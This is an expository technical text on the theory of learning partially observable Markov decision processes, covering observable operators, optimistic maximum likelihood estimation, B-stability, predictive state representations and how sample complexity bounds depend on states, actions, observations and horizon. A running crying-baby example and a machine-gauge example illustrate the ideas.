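The learner normally receives m and α in advance. The algorithms of Jin and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues both begin by discarding every candidate model whose smallest singular value is below α, so setting α too high can discard the true model before any data arrives. Setting it too low is safe but weakens the guarantee. If the learner assumes 0.02 when the true value is 0.2, 1/α² is a hundred times too large.

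In the single-step case, someone who knows how noisy a sensor is can work out a safe α without knowing the dynamics. This is harder for m ≥ 2, because the entries of the m-step matrix depend on the transition kernel, which is part of what the learner is trying to learn.

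## How does an algorithm learn a POMDP from polynomially many samples?

A learner cannot count transitions between states it never sees. But if the observations are revealing, it can describe the whole system using only observations and actions, and fit that description to data.

### Observable operators

Suppose the emission matrix E has rank S. Then there is a matrix E⁺ that reverses it, so that E⁺E is the identity. The standard choice is the *pseudo-inverse*. For an observation o and an action a, the *observable operator* is the O-by-O matrix

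B(o, a) = E · P_a · D_o · E⁺.

P_a is the S-by-S transition matrix for action a, and D_o is a diagonal matrix with the probability of o in each hidden state. The operator's factors act on a vector of observation probabilities from right to left. E⁺ turns the observation probabilities into a belief, D_o multiplies each state's entry by the probability of o in that state, P_a moves the belief one step forward, and E turns the result into probabilities of the next observation. This is the belief update without the final rescaling. If the transition and emission matrices change from step to step, each step has its own operators.

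Let q₁ be the vector of probabilities of the first observation. A chain of operators gives the probability of any sequence of observations when the agent takes the actions a₁, …, a_{H−1}:

P(o₁, …, o_H | a₁, …, a_{H−1}) = [B(o_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) ⋯ B(o₁, a₁) q₁]_{o_H},

where the subscript on the bracket picks out the entry for the last observation. Jin and colleagues trace the idea to early work on automata and to Herbert Jaeger's observable operator models of 2000.

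In the crying baby example, the operator for hearing crying and then ignoring the baby is

| | crying | quiet |
|---|---|---|
| crying an hour later | 0.818 | −0.072 |
| quiet an hour later | 0.182 | 0.072 |

An hour after a feeding, the baby cries with probability 0.17 and is quiet with probability 0.83. Multiplying the operator by (0.17, 0.83) gives (0.079, 0.091). The first number is the probability that the baby cries at both one o'clock and two, and the second is the probability that it cries at one but is quiet at two. They add up to 0.17, the probability of crying at one, and the calculation doesn't involve hunger. The operator has a negative entry, so it is not itself a table of probabilities.

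The constant α enters through E⁺. A revealing emission matrix shrinks differences between beliefs by a factor of at most 1/α. E⁺ reverses this, so it can magnify errors by up to 1/α. For the matrix with 0.6 and 0.4, E⁺ has the entries 3 and −2, and an error of 0.01 in the probability of observation 1 becomes 0.05 in the probability of state 1. For the matrix with 0.51 and 0.49, the same error becomes 0.5.

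### Solving for the operators

A learner can estimate operators from three consecutive observations. Fix two actions, one for the previous step and one for the current step. Let N be the table of probabilities of the previous and the current observation, and let M_o be the table for the previous and the next observation, restricted to cases in which the current observation is o. Jin and colleagues show that

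B(o, a) · N = M_o.

Both tables contain only frequencies that the learner can record, so it can solve the equation for B(o, a), at least for the mixtures of states that its data cover.

*Spectral methods* estimate hidden-state models from such tables by matrix and tensor decompositions. In 2016, Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar used them to prove a regret bound for POMDPs, and Guo, Doroudi and Brunskill used them to prove a PAC bound. Jin and colleagues point out that both results assume away exploration. Guo's group assumes that a constant number of random actions reaches every hidden state with a reasonable probability. Azizzadenesheli's group considers memoryless policies that all visit every state and take every action reasonably often. Both groups also assume full-rank transition matrices, which excludes even the crying baby problem. Feeding always leads to a sated baby, so the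 sound after a feeding doesn't depend on the state before it, and the table N has rank one.

Jin and colleagues drop these assumptions in an algorithm called OOM-UCB (observable operator model with upper confidence bound). It keeps the set of models whose operators satisfy the equations up to sampling error, and in each round it picks the policy with the highest value under any model in the set. For every step and every pair of actions, it follows this policy up to two steps before that step, takes the two actions, and records the observations before, between, and after them. In the running example, this takes 19 × 16 = 304 episodes per round.

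When the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the number of rounds is at most of order H⁴S⁶A⁴O³/(α⁸ε²), ignoring logarithms. This was the first polynomial bound for a class of POMDPs in which the learner must explore strategically. It covers only the undercomplete case, because the formula for the operators requires the emission matrix to have rank S.

### Optimistic maximum likelihood estimation

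Liu and colleagues replace the equations with a simpler test of how well a model explains the data. Their algorithm, *optimistic maximum likelihood estimation* (OMLE), works as follows in the single-step revealing case:

1. Start with the set of all POMDPs that have the given S, A, O and H and whose emission matrices all have a smallest singular value of at least α.
2. Among all models in the set and all policies, find the pair with the highest value.
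3. Play this policy for one episode, and record the policy and the *trajectory*, which is the sequence of observations and actions.
4. Compute the log-likelihood of every model, which is the sum, over all episodes so far, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded trajectory. Keep the models from the original set whose log-likelihood is within β of the highest, and return to line 2.

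After K rounds, OMLE outputs one of its K policies at random. Observable operators appear nowhere in the algorithm, only in the proof.

A coin example illustrates line 4. If the learner has seen 60 heads in 100 flips, the log-likelihood of a bias p is 60 log p + 40 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.6. With β = 3, the set contains all biases from about 0.48 to 0.71. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the same β leaves only the biases from about 0.56 to 0.64. The set shrinks because β stays fixed while evidence against wrong models accumulates.

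Line 2 handles exploration. If the chosen policy does as well as the chosen model predicts, the learner has found a good policy. If it does not, its trajectories differ from the model's predictions, and after enough of them the learner removes the model from the set. How much the learner gains from this depends on how many other models it removes at the same time. On the combination lock, each failure eliminates only one combination, so optimism is no better than guessing. Line 1 excludes the lock because the lock's blank observations give α = 0.

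Playing only the optimistic policy is not enough in the multi-step case, because it may never take the actions that reveal the state. Suppose the baby may also be teething. The optimistic policy might ignore the baby all night, even though a feeding followed by another hour of listening would give much better evidence. So in each round, multi-step OMLE plays one episode for each h from 0 to H − m, following the optimistic policy for the first h steps and then acting uniformly at random. In the running example with m = 2, a round has 19 episodes.

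OMLE's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, T, because it keeps taking random actions in some of them. Its sample complexity is still of order 1/ε², because it can output an optimistic policy without having played it in full. To lower the regret, the learner can explore for a while and then commit to the policy it has found, which gives regret of order T^(2/3). In the single-step case, OMLE plays its optimistic policies without added random actions, and its regret is of order √T.

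### How wide the set has to be

The allowance β must be large enough to keep the true model in the set, and how large depends on the number of wrong models. For each wrong model, take the ratio of the probability it gives the data to the probability the true model gives. The expected value of this ratio is at most 1, because weighting the ratio for each possible trajectory by the trajectory's true probability cancels the true probabilities and leaves a sum of the wrong model's probabilities, which is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio therefore exceeds e^β with probability at most e^(−β). With N wrong models, the probability that any of their ratios exceeds e^β is at most N · e^(−β), which equals δ if β = log(N/δ).

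POMDPs of a given size form a continuum, so N would be infinite. Statisticians therefore group similar models into brackets. A *bracket* [l, u] consists of all functions that lie between a lower function l and an upper function u on every trajectory. Its size is the maximum over all policies π of the sum of π(τ) · (u(τ) − l(τ)) over trajectories τ, where π(τ) is the probability that the policy takes the actions in τ when it sees the observations in τ. The *bracketing number* N(ε) of a class of models is the smallest number of brackets of size below ε that together contain every model in the class.

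For a single coin, the bracket with lower function (0.48, 0.48) and upper function (0.52, 0.52) for heads and tails contains all biases from 0.48 to 0.52. Its size is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Twenty-five such brackets contain every possible coin, so N(0.1) is at most 25. If the agent can choose which of ten coins to flip, a bracket needs an interval for each coin, and 25^10, or about 10^14, brackets suffice. The natural logarithm of this number is about 32. With brackets ten times narrower, it would be about 55. The logarithm grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but only slowly as the brackets narrow.

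The upper function of a bracket is at least as large as every model inside it, so if its likelihood ratio stays below e^β, so do the ratios of all those models. Its values add up to slightly more than 1, but if the bracket's size is at most 1/T, the excess contributes a factor of at most (1 + 1/T)^T, which is less than e, over T episodes. An ordinary list of representative models would not work as well, because a representative might give probability zero to a trajectory that has occurred while nearby models give it a small positive probability. The representative's ratio would then not bound theirs.

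Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic MLE*, prove that a β of order log(T · N(1/T)/δ) is enough for any class of models. For tabular POMDPs, log N is about H(S²A + SO), or 18,000 in the running example, ignoring logarithmic factors. OMLE therefore keeps a model until some other model makes the data roughly e^18,000 times more likely.

### Why the learner runs out of surprises

When the true model is in the set, the optimistic model assigns the chosen policy a value of at least V*, since otherwise line 2 would have picked the true model and its best policy. The learner's loss in an episode is then at most the predicted value of the policy it plays minus the actual value. If total reward is at most 1, that difference is at most half the ℓ₁ distance between the predicted and actual distributions over trajectories. The rest of the proof shows that this distance is small in most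 episodes.

Likelihood limits the distance for policies the learner has already played. Liu and colleagues show that for every model in the set, the squared distances over all past episodes add up to at most a constant times β. If β = 18,000 and we ignore the constant, the average squared distance after 1.8 million episodes is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a distance of 0.1. This is the log N/ε² rule from ordinary statistics. It holds for POMDPs, but only for predictions about past policies, so it doesn't help with the next combination on the lock.

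To get from past policies to the next one, the proof compares the operators of the two models. Let primes mark the estimated model. The difference between two products of operators splits into terms with one error each, as in

B₂′B₁′q′ − B₂B₁q = B₂′B₁′(q′ − q) + B₂′(B₁′ − B₁)q + (B₂′ − B₂)B₁q.

In each term, the true operators act first, then a single error enters, and the estimated operators carry it to the end of the episode. Each operator contains E⁺, which can magnify an error by a factor of up to 1/α, but the E⁺ in each operator cancels the E on the left of the operator before it, so only one E⁺ remains in the whole chain. The other factors are probabilities, which do not magnify errors. Jin and colleagues bound the total magnification by √S/α. For the matrix with 0.6 and 0.4, an error in the first operator can grow at most fivefold by the end of a 20-step episode. If it grew fivefold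 at each of the 18 later steps, it would become about 4 × 10^12 times larger. The remaining E⁺ belongs to the estimated model, so line 1 of OMLE has to discard models with a small singular value.

The errors therefore add up over the steps instead of multiplying. The error at each step depends on how wrong the estimated operator is about the vectors that the true operators produce. Each of these vectors is E times an unnormalized belief, so they all lie in a space with at most S dimensions, however many histories there are. The proof does not need the operators to be accurate in every direction. If a hidden state is almost impossible to reach, the learner can't estimate its effect, but the state also contributes almost nothing to the error.

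The final step is a pigeonhole argument. Suppose, for simplicity, that each episode passes through exactly one of S directions at a given step, and that the squared errors of a model in the set add up to at most C over past episodes. If n of those episodes went through a certain direction, the model's error in that direction is at most √(C/n), so the error can be large only in directions that have rarely been tested. The sum of 1/√n over the first N visits to a direction is less than 2√N, so the total error over K episodes in S directions is at most about 2√(CSK). The average error is then at most about 2√(CS/K), which falls below ε once K exceeds about 4CS/ε².

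Real beliefs are mixtures, so a new vector is usually partly familiar and partly new. The *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for this situation, bounds how often a model can fit all past data and still be wrong about the next case. For linear predictions in S dimensions, it is S up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues bound the sum of absolute errors over past episodes, so they need an ℓ₁ version of the argument, in which S² replaces S.

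Chen and colleagues, in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability*, remove the extra factor of S by measuring the difference between distributions with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. This lets them bound the sum of squared errors instead, which is a stronger starting point, and the ordinary ℓ₂ argument is then enough.

### Predictive states and core tests

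The proof uses hidden states only to show that predictions vary in few directions and that errors do not grow much. In 2001, Littman and Sutton had proposed the *predictive state representation* (PSR), a model that keeps only those two features and has no hidden states. In a PSR, a *test* is a possible future, such as "the baby cries, then cries again if the parent ignores it". The probability of a test after a given history is the probability of the test's observations if the agent takes the test's actions. The probabilities of a set of *core tests* determine the probability of every other test through a fixed linear formula.

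In the crying baby example, the two one-hour tests "crying" and "quiet" are core tests. If their probabilities are q and 1 − q, the test in the last paragraph has probability 0.818q − 0.072(1 − q), and the coefficients 0.818 and −0.072 form the first row of the operator. If teething is a third possibility, the set of core tests also needs longer tests, such as those that include a feeding.

The *rank* of a PSR is the number of independent directions in which histories can change the predictions. In a POMDP it is at most S, because a history affects the future only through the belief, which has S entries. Some systems have finite rank even though no finite-state POMDP can describe them over an infinite horizon.

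The *core action sequences* are the distinct action sequences that occur in the core tests. The bounds below depend on their number U, which can be much smaller than the number of core tests. In an m-step revealing POMDP, U is at most A^(m−1), because the core tests can be all sequences of m observations and m − 1 actions. For m = 1, the only core action sequence is the empty one, so U = 1. If the parent knows that a feeding separates the three conditions of the teething baby, U is also 1, and the learner does not have to try alternatives to feeding.

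A small rank and few core tests do not guarantee that a PSR can be learned from few samples. In *Optimistic MLE*, Liu and colleagues construct PSRs with a constant number of observations, actions and core tests for which every algorithm needs on the order of 2^H episodes. In these systems, the probabilities of the core tests determine the probabilities of all other futures, but the coefficients are enormous, so the learner would have to estimate the core tests' probabilities very precisely.

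*B-stability*, the condition of Chen and colleagues, limits this effect. Take any vector x of errors in the probabilities of the core tests at some step, and let the operators carry it to the end of the episode. The PSR is B-stable with parameter Λ if, for every policy,

Σ π(τ) · |error in the probability of τ| ≤ Λ · ‖x‖∗,

where the sum is over all complete futures τ and π(τ) is the probability that the policy takes the actions in τ. The norm ‖x‖∗ is between ‖x‖₁/√U and ‖x‖₁. An m-step α-revealing POMDP is B-stable with Λ at most √S/α, which is about 16 in the running example if α = 0.2. A decodable POMDP has Λ = 1. That is how one condition covers both families.

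### The general bound

Chen and colleagues run OMLE on PSRs. In each round and for each step h, their version follows the optimistic policy up to that step, takes one random action and then a random core action sequence. For a class of B-stable PSRs in which the true model has rank d, the number of episodes that suffices is, up to logarithmic factors,

d · A · U · H² · log N · Λ²/ε²,

where log N is the log-bracketing number and total reward is at most 1. It appears to be still the sharpest bound of this generality.

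For m-step revealing POMDPs, this becomes S²A^m H² log N/(α²ε²). The table compares it with the earlier bounds for the running example, assuming m = 1 and α = 0.2 and leaving out logarithmic factors. In all the formulas, total reward is scaled to be at most 1.

| Method | Episodes that suffice | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | A^(H−1) · log N/ε² | 5 × 10^17 |
| OOM-UCB (Jin and colleagues) | H³S⁶A⁶O³/(α⁸ε²) | 2 × 10^26 |
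| OMLE (Liu and colleagues) | S⁴A²H⁶ log N/(α⁴ε²) | 1 × 10^22 |
| OMLE (Chen and colleagues) | S²AH² log N/(α²ε²) | 7 × 10^12 |

The first two polynomial bounds are worse than the exponential one at this size. They show that the number of samples needed does not have to grow exponentially with the horizon, but for a 20-step problem, acting at random has a better guarantee. The bound of Chen and colleagues is the only one in the table that is lower than the bound for random actions, by a factor of about 70,000. It is still about 90 million times the 80,000 episodes of the fully observable benchmark.

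In the decodable case, the bound is SA^m H² log N/ε² episodes. This answered an open question from Efroni and colleagues, whose own bound scales with the complexity of a class of value functions. They had asked whether the tabular case could be learned with a number of episodes polynomial in S, A, O and H, apart from a factor of A^m. A simpler method, which treats each recent history as a state, needs (OA)^m H/ε² episodes, and this grows much faster with m. For the running example with m = 2, the simpler method needs 80 million episodes, while the first bound gives about 10^11. The first bound is smaller only from m = 4 onward.

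The combination lock also fits the formula. With core tests that last the whole episode, it is a PSR of rank 2 with A^(H−1) core action sequences, so U is exponential in the horizon. The general bound on the number of episodes is then at least as large as the lower bound, as it must be.

### Other algorithms and other routes

Chen and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for two other algorithms, which keep a probability distribution over models where OMLE keeps a set. In each episode, *Estimation-to-Decisions* chooses how to explore by trading off the loss of the policy it would output against the information it expects to gain, measured by the Hellinger distance between the models' predictions. Its bound avoids a logarithmic factor in OMLE's, but requires d to be at least the rank of every model in the class, not only the true one. *Optimistic posterior sampling* draws a model at random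 from a distribution that favours models with a high likelihood and a high value. The *generalized eluder coefficient*, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2022, expresses the pigeonhole step as a single number for a whole problem. It measures how large the errors on new policies can be relative to the errors on past ones, and a small coefficient implies that optimistic algorithms of this type learn efficiently.

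All of these algorithms assume unlimited computation. Line 2 of OMLE searches over all models and all policies, and enumerating the models takes time exponential in the number of parameters.

The general bound depends on the number of observations only through log N. Liu and colleagues use this in *Optimistic MLE* to cover sensors with infinitely many readings, such as a gauge with Gaussian noise. The smallest singular value is a poor measure for these sensors, as it was for the gauge with five readings per state, so they use a multi-step version of γ-observability. They also replace the pseudo-inverse in the operators, whose ℓ₁ norm can grow with the number of observations, with another matrix that reverses E and whose norm does not grow this way.

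*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) reaches a polynomial bound without a revealing condition. Its algorithm approximates the belief with a particle filter, a set of weighted sampled states. The paper assumes bounded observation densities, which limit how much a single observation can change the weights and keep data from one policy useful for evaluating another. Like the spectral methods of 2016, it also assumes that the transitions spread the system over the hidden states, which removes much of the exploration problem. The learner only has to try every action, which it does by occasionally acting at random. The regret is of order T^(3/4) over T steps, so the average loss falls to ε only after about 1/ε⁴ steps. If the learner starts with enough data covering the best policy, it no longer needs the random actions, and the regret falls to order √T.

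## Where do the factors of states, actions and observations come from?

The best known upper bound on the number of episodes needed to learn an m-step α-revealing POMDP is, ignoring logarithmic factors,

S² · O · A^m · (1 + SA/O) · H³/(α²ε²).

Chen and colleagues derive it in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* by applying the general bound for B-stable PSRs to their own definition of α. No later paper appears to have improved it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies games against an opponent that reacts to the learner, and for the single-agent case it still quotes regret bounds of order √(dT), where d is H·S²·A times a power of O.

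Because S²O(1 + SA/O) equals S(S²A + SO), the bound is also a product of simpler factors:

S × A^m × H² × 1/α² × H(S²A + SO) × 1/ε².

The table gives their values in the running example, with m = 1 and α = 0.2.

| Factor | Origin | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| S | rank | 10 |
| A^m | trying action sequences | 4 |
| H² | H episodes per round, errors at H steps | 400 |
| 1/α² | turning observation errors into belief errors | 25 |
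| H(S²A + SO) | log-bracketing number | 18,000 |
| 1/ε² | accuracy | 100 |

The product is about 7 × 10^11 episodes. The fully observable benchmark, SAH/ε² = 80,000, contains S, A, 1/ε² and one factor of H. The POMDP bound multiplies this by the remaining factors, 20 × 25 × 18,000, or 9 million.

### One factor at a time

The factor S is the rank, which is the number of directions in which predictions can change. It comes from the pigeonhole step, where the number of episodes grows in proportion to the rank.

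The factor A^m comes from the m random actions that OMLE takes after following its optimistic policy up to some step. The first action provides data on how each action changes the hidden state. OMLE takes the later ones because only some action sequences lead to observations that distinguish the states. Any particular sequence of m actions comes up, on average, in one episode out of A^m. In the running example, that is one in 4 with m = 1 and one in 16 with m = 2.

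One factor of H in H² is the number of episodes in a round, since OMLE plays a separate episode for each step. The other arises because the loss of a policy is at most the sum of the errors at the H steps, but the data only limit the sum of their squares. For example, twenty errors of 0.01 add up to 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.002. A single error whose square is 0.002 would be only about 0.045. Spreading the error evenly over the steps can therefore make the loss √H times larger, and OMLE then needs H times as many rounds to reduce the loss to the same level.

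The factor 1/α² appeared in the example with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, where hiding the state multiplied the number of episodes by 25.

The log-bracketing number is the amount of evidence the learner needs before it can safely discard a model. It contains the third factor of H because the transition and emission tables may differ from step to step. If the machine in the running example followed the same rules in every shift, and the learner knew this, there would be about 900 unknowns instead of 18,000, and the bound would be 20 times smaller.

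This last factor is the largest, and it most clearly overstates what learning requires. Suppose the gauge in the running example has ten readings and each identifies one state. The system is then fully observable, α is 1, and 80,000 episodes suffice up to logarithmic factors. The POMDP bound gives 10 × 4 × 400 × 10,000 × 100, or 1.6 × 10^10 episodes, 200,000 times as many. The benchmark algorithm only has to estimate the average future reward after each action, whereas OMLE looks for a model that predicts whole trajectories. Chen and colleagues point out that the best upper bounds mostly come from general-purpose algorithms not tailored to POMDPs, so their factors may not reflect real limits.

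### Why papers print different powers of S

In *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability*, Chen and colleagues give a bound of S²A^m/α² times H² log N/ε². The later paper has S in place of S² for the same algorithm. The general bound contains Λ², where Λ limits how much an error in the learner's predictions can grow by the end of the episode. The relation between Λ and α depends on the norm that defines α.

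| How α measures errors in observations and beliefs | Λ is at most | Bound, without H² log N/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length for both (smallest singular value) | √S/α | S²A^m/α² |
| Sum of absolute values for both | √(A^(m−1))/α | SA^(2m−1)/α² |
| Mixed norm for observations, sum of absolute values for beliefs | 1/α | SA^m/α² |

The mixed norm adds the absolute errors separately for each sequence of m − 1 actions, then takes the Euclidean length of the A^(m−1) sums. For m = 1 there is only one such sequence, the empty one, so the last two rows are identical.

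The first row has an extra factor of S because the proof needs a bound on the sum of the absolute errors in the belief, and the singular value bounds only their Euclidean length. Ten errors of 0.1 have a Euclidean length of 0.32 but add up to 1. The sum can be up to √S times the length, which becomes a factor of S in the number of episodes.

The same POMDP has a different α in each of the three rows, so comparing the powers alone is misleading. For the noisy sensor with ten states, α is 0.5 as a singular value and 0.36 in the mixed norm, so S²/α² is 400 with the first and S/α² is about 78 with the second. For the gauge with five readings reserved for each state, S²/α² is 500 and S/α² is 10. The bound in the last row is never larger than the one in the first, because 1/α in the mixed norm is at most √S times 1/α as a singular value. If both constants are 0.2, as the earlier calculations assumed,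 the running example needs 7 × 10^12 episodes according to the first row and 7 × 10^11 according to the last.

Chen and colleagues chose the mixed norm in the later paper because it narrows the gap between upper and lower bounds. They also argue that it is more natural, because the sum of absolute differences between two distributions is twice their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

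### When transitions dominate and when observations do

The emission part of the log-bracketing number, SO, is larger than the transition part, S²A, when O exceeds SA. In the running example, SA is 40 and O is 50, so the two parts are close.

Suppose the machine has 100 states instead of ten, with the same four actions and fifty readings. The transition kernel then has 40,000 unknowns per step, and the emission matrix has 5,000. A single reading can no longer distinguish all mixtures of states, so m has to be at least 2. With m = 2 and α = 0.2, the bound is 1.4 × 10^15 episodes, 2,000 times the bound for the running example. The rank contributes a factor of 10, the extra random action a factor of 4, and the log-bracketing number a factor of 50.

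| | S = 10 | S = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transition unknowns per step, S²A | 400 | 40,000 |
| Emission unknowns per step, SO | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1 + SA/O | 1.8 | 9 |
| Log-bracketing number | 18,000 | 900,000 |
| Effect of doubling O on the bound | × 1.6 | × 1.1 |
| Effect of doubling S on the bound | × 5.8 | × 7.6 |

When O is much larger than SA, the bound is close to S²OA^m H³/(α²ε²) and grows in proportion to the number of observations. When O is much smaller than SA, the bound is close to S³A^(m+1)H³/(α²ε²), and the number of observations barely affects it. Chen and colleagues call the first case the rich-observation regime and compare upper and lower bounds in that regime.

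In the rich-observation regime, a learner might round the readings to reduce the number of unknowns. Rounding the running example's 50 readings to 10 would cut the unknowns per step from 900 to 500. But rounding also discards information, and if that lowered α from 0.2 to 0.15, 1/α² would rise by a factor of 1.8 and cancel the gain. In the second regime, rounding hardly reduces the count.

### How the bound came down

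The table shows how the polynomial bound has changed since the first one in 2020, leaving out powers of H, the factor 1/ε² and logarithms.

| Analysis | Episodes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, m = 1 | S⁶A⁶O³/α⁸ | first bound, from equations for the operators |
| Liu and colleagues, m = 1, optimistic policy only | S⁴A²O²/α⁴ × log N | likelihood replaces the equations |
| Liu and colleagues, any m, with random actions | S⁴A^(6m−4)/α⁴ × log N | random actions remove O² |
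| Chen and colleagues, B-stability | S²A^m/α² × log N | squared errors, and one conversion by 1/α instead of two |
| Chen and colleagues, lower bounds paper | SA^m/α² × log N | a different norm for α |

The O² in the second row comes from the way Liu and colleagues add up errors in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* Their proof bounds the total error of the operator for one observation-action pair, then adds OA copies of that bound. This puts a factor of OA into the regret and therefore O²A² into the number of episodes. They remark that a learner can avoid the factor of O in the regret by adding random actions after the optimistic policy, as in the multi-step version of the algorithm. In the running example, this change alone reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 2,500.

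The powers of S and 1/α in the same analysis come from two conversions between observations and beliefs, and from a pigeonhole step. Likelihood limits the errors in the predicted probabilities of trajectories, but the proof requires the errors of individual operators. Isolating the operator at one step means subtracting the error built up in earlier steps, which the estimated operator can magnify by a factor of √S/α. The proof then converts the operator errors back to trajectory errors, because the loss of a policy depends on trajectories, and the errors can again grow by a factor of √S/α. The two conversions multiply the error by S/α² and therefore the number of episodes by S²/α⁴. The pigeonhole step for absolute errors contributes another S², for a total of S⁴/α⁴.

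Chen and colleagues need only one conversion because they define the error at each step to include the effect of the later operators. They never have to separate the error from those operators and recombine them. This conversion contributes a factor of S/α² to the number of episodes. They also work with squared errors, for which the pigeonhole step contributes only a factor of S, so the total is S²/α².

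Tracking squared errors also explains much of the fall in the power of A. Suppose the optimistic policy would take one particular sequence of m actions. Random actions produce that sequence with probability 1/A^m, so the policy's average absolute error can be A^m times the average error in the data. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the error, which gives a factor of A^(2m). If the proof tracks squared errors, the average squared error can be A^m times as large, and the number of episodes grows by a factor of only A^m. For m = 1 this explains the whole difference between A² and A. For larger m the earlier analysis has further powers of A, and for m = 2 the exponent falls from 8 to 2. When the total reward is at most 1, the factor H⁶ log N also fell to H² log N.

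For the running example with m = 2 and α = 0.2, the third row of the table gives about 5 × 10^25 episodes, the fourth 3 × 10^13 and the fifth 3 × 10^12.

The improvement was even larger for PSRs in general. In *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2022) had proved a bound of order d⁴A⁴U⁹H⁶ · log(N·O)/(α⁶ε²), where d is the rank, U is the number of core action sequences, and α is a regularity constant of the PSR. In terms of the same constant, Chen and colleagues obtained dAU²H² log N/(α²ε²). With four core action sequences, the factor that depends on U falls from 262,144 to 16.

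None of these savings carry over completely to regret, because random actions lose reward. In the single-step case, where regret of order √T is possible, the best bound in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* is of order

√(S²O²A(1 + SA/O)H³T/α²).

The expression under the root has one more factor of O than the sample complexity bound. If a learner used this regret bound to find a 0.1-optimal policy in the running example, it would need 50 times as many episodes, about 4 × 10^13.

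### Does the number of observations have to appear?

The best sample complexity bound depends on O only through the log-bracketing number. Some dependence on O is unavoidable for a learner with no prior information about the sensor, as a lower bound in the next section shows.

A learner that knows the form of the noise has fewer unknowns. Suppose the learner knows that the gauge in the running example shows a level that depends on the machine's condition, plus Gaussian noise, but does not know the level or the spread for any condition. Each state then has two unknowns, which makes 20 at each step instead of 500. The log-bracketing number falls from about 18,000 to about 8,400 and does not depend on how many decimals the gauge displays. It does not fall further because the 400 unknowns of the transition kernel remain.

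We can use this only if the rest of the analysis doesn't depend on O either. Liu and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind for revealing POMDPs in *Optimistic MLE*. They had to deal with several places where O enters the earlier proof.

One source is the definition of α, which is based on the smallest singular value of the emission matrix. Suppose a machine has two conditions, and its readings are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centred on 0.25 in one condition and on −0.25 in the other. The smallest singular value is about 0.04 if the display shows one decimal and about 0.004 if it shows three. The extra decimals therefore make 1/α² a hundred times larger, although they can only help the learner. The cause is the same as for the gauge with five readings per state. The constant in the observability condition, which Liu and colleagues use instead, is about 0.2 for any number of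 decimals and for continuous readings.

A single reading of a continuous gauge also has probability zero, so it cannot serve as a core test. Liu and colleagues describe two remedies. The more concrete one is to group the observations, so that a core test checks whether the next readings fall into a given set of possible futures. In the Gaussian example, two groups are enough, one for readings above zero and one for those below. The first condition gives a reading above zero with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so the grouped gauge has the same emission matrix as the earlier example, with a constant of 0.2. Grouping loses nothing here, because no other set of readings distinguishes the two conditions better than the set above zero.

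The groups are used only in the analysis, and the algorithm computes the likelihood of the exact readings without them. The number of groups can be as large as needed, because the bound depends on the number of core action sequences, and a finer grouping of the observations does not change the actions. The other remedy is to keep infinitely many core tests and replace vectors and matrices with functions and linear operators.

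The proof must then avoid adding up one error term per observation. Liu and colleagues prove a version of the pigeonhole step for sums of absolute values whose bound does not depend on the number of terms. This requires describing each vector of core test probabilities, which may have millions of entries, by r coordinates that are not much larger than the original entries, where r is the rank. They use a *barycentric spanner*, which is a set of r of these vectors such that every other vector is a linear combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1.

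The resulting number of episodes is log N/ε² times a polynomial in the rank d, the number U of core action sequences, A, H and 1/γ, where γ is a constant for how much errors can grow. It depends on O only through log N. Chen and colleagues extract a rate of d²A⁵U³H⁴ log N/(γ⁴ε²) from the proofs. Their own analysis, which uses B-stability, gives a smaller rate of dAU²H² log N/(γ²ε²) under the same condition.

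In exchange, the theorem requires the learner to start with a class that contains the true model. If the gauge's noise is not Gaussian, the theorem gives no guarantee for a class that contains only Gaussian gauges. A larger class is more likely to contain the true model, but its log-bracketing number is higher.

The same trade-off applies to the hidden states. Liu and colleagues show that the log-bracketing number of all PSRs with rank r and finite numbers of observations and actions is at most of order r²OAH², up to a logarithmic factor. In the running example, this is 8 million, compared with 18,000 for POMDPs. Without hidden states, each observation-action pair can have its own r-by-r operator at every step, for a total of r²OA numbers per step. In a POMDP, the operators for all pairs share one transition kernel and one emission matrix, so there are S²A + SO unknowns instead of S²AO.

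Chen and colleagues show in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* that, without further assumptions, the log covering number of the model class, which is closely related to the log-bracketing number, cannot be replaced by that of the policy class or the value class. Such a replacement could have lowered the number of samples needed, since the goal is a good policy and there could be far fewer candidate policies or value functions than models. Their result answers a question that earlier work on general decision-making problems had left open.

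### Low-rank transitions

The explicit part of the bound can also be independent of the number of states. A POMDP has *transition rank* d if the table of next-state probabilities, with a column for each pair of state and action, has rank d. Suppose the machine with 100 states always moves to one of five typical conditions, each a fixed distribution over the 100 states, and the current state and the maintenance affect only how likely each condition is. The transition rank is then at most 5. Whatever happened earlier, the belief before the next reading is a weighted average of the same five distributions, so the history affects predictions only through the five weights.

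The factor S = 100 in the bound becomes d = 5. The transition kernel also has fewer unknowns, because it is the product of an S-by-d table with 500 entries and a d-by-SA table with 2,000, while a general kernel has 40,000. Including the 5,000 unknowns of the emission matrix, the total per step falls from 45,000 to 7,500. Together these changes make the bound 120 times smaller, about 1.2 × 10^13 episodes for m = 2. Low rank may even make m = 1 possible with only 50 readings, since the observations need only distinguish mixtures that the transitions can produce.

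For infinite or very large state spaces, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of

d · A^(2m−1) · H² · log N · ν²/ε²

in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability*. Here ν is the largest factor by which errors grow when the learner goes from observations back to states, measured by sums of absolute values, so it plays the part of 1/α. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Embed to Control Partially Observed Systems*, had obtained a bound with (log N)² and ν⁴, and had also assumed that the past few steps carry enough information about the current state. Chen and colleagues do not need that assumption.

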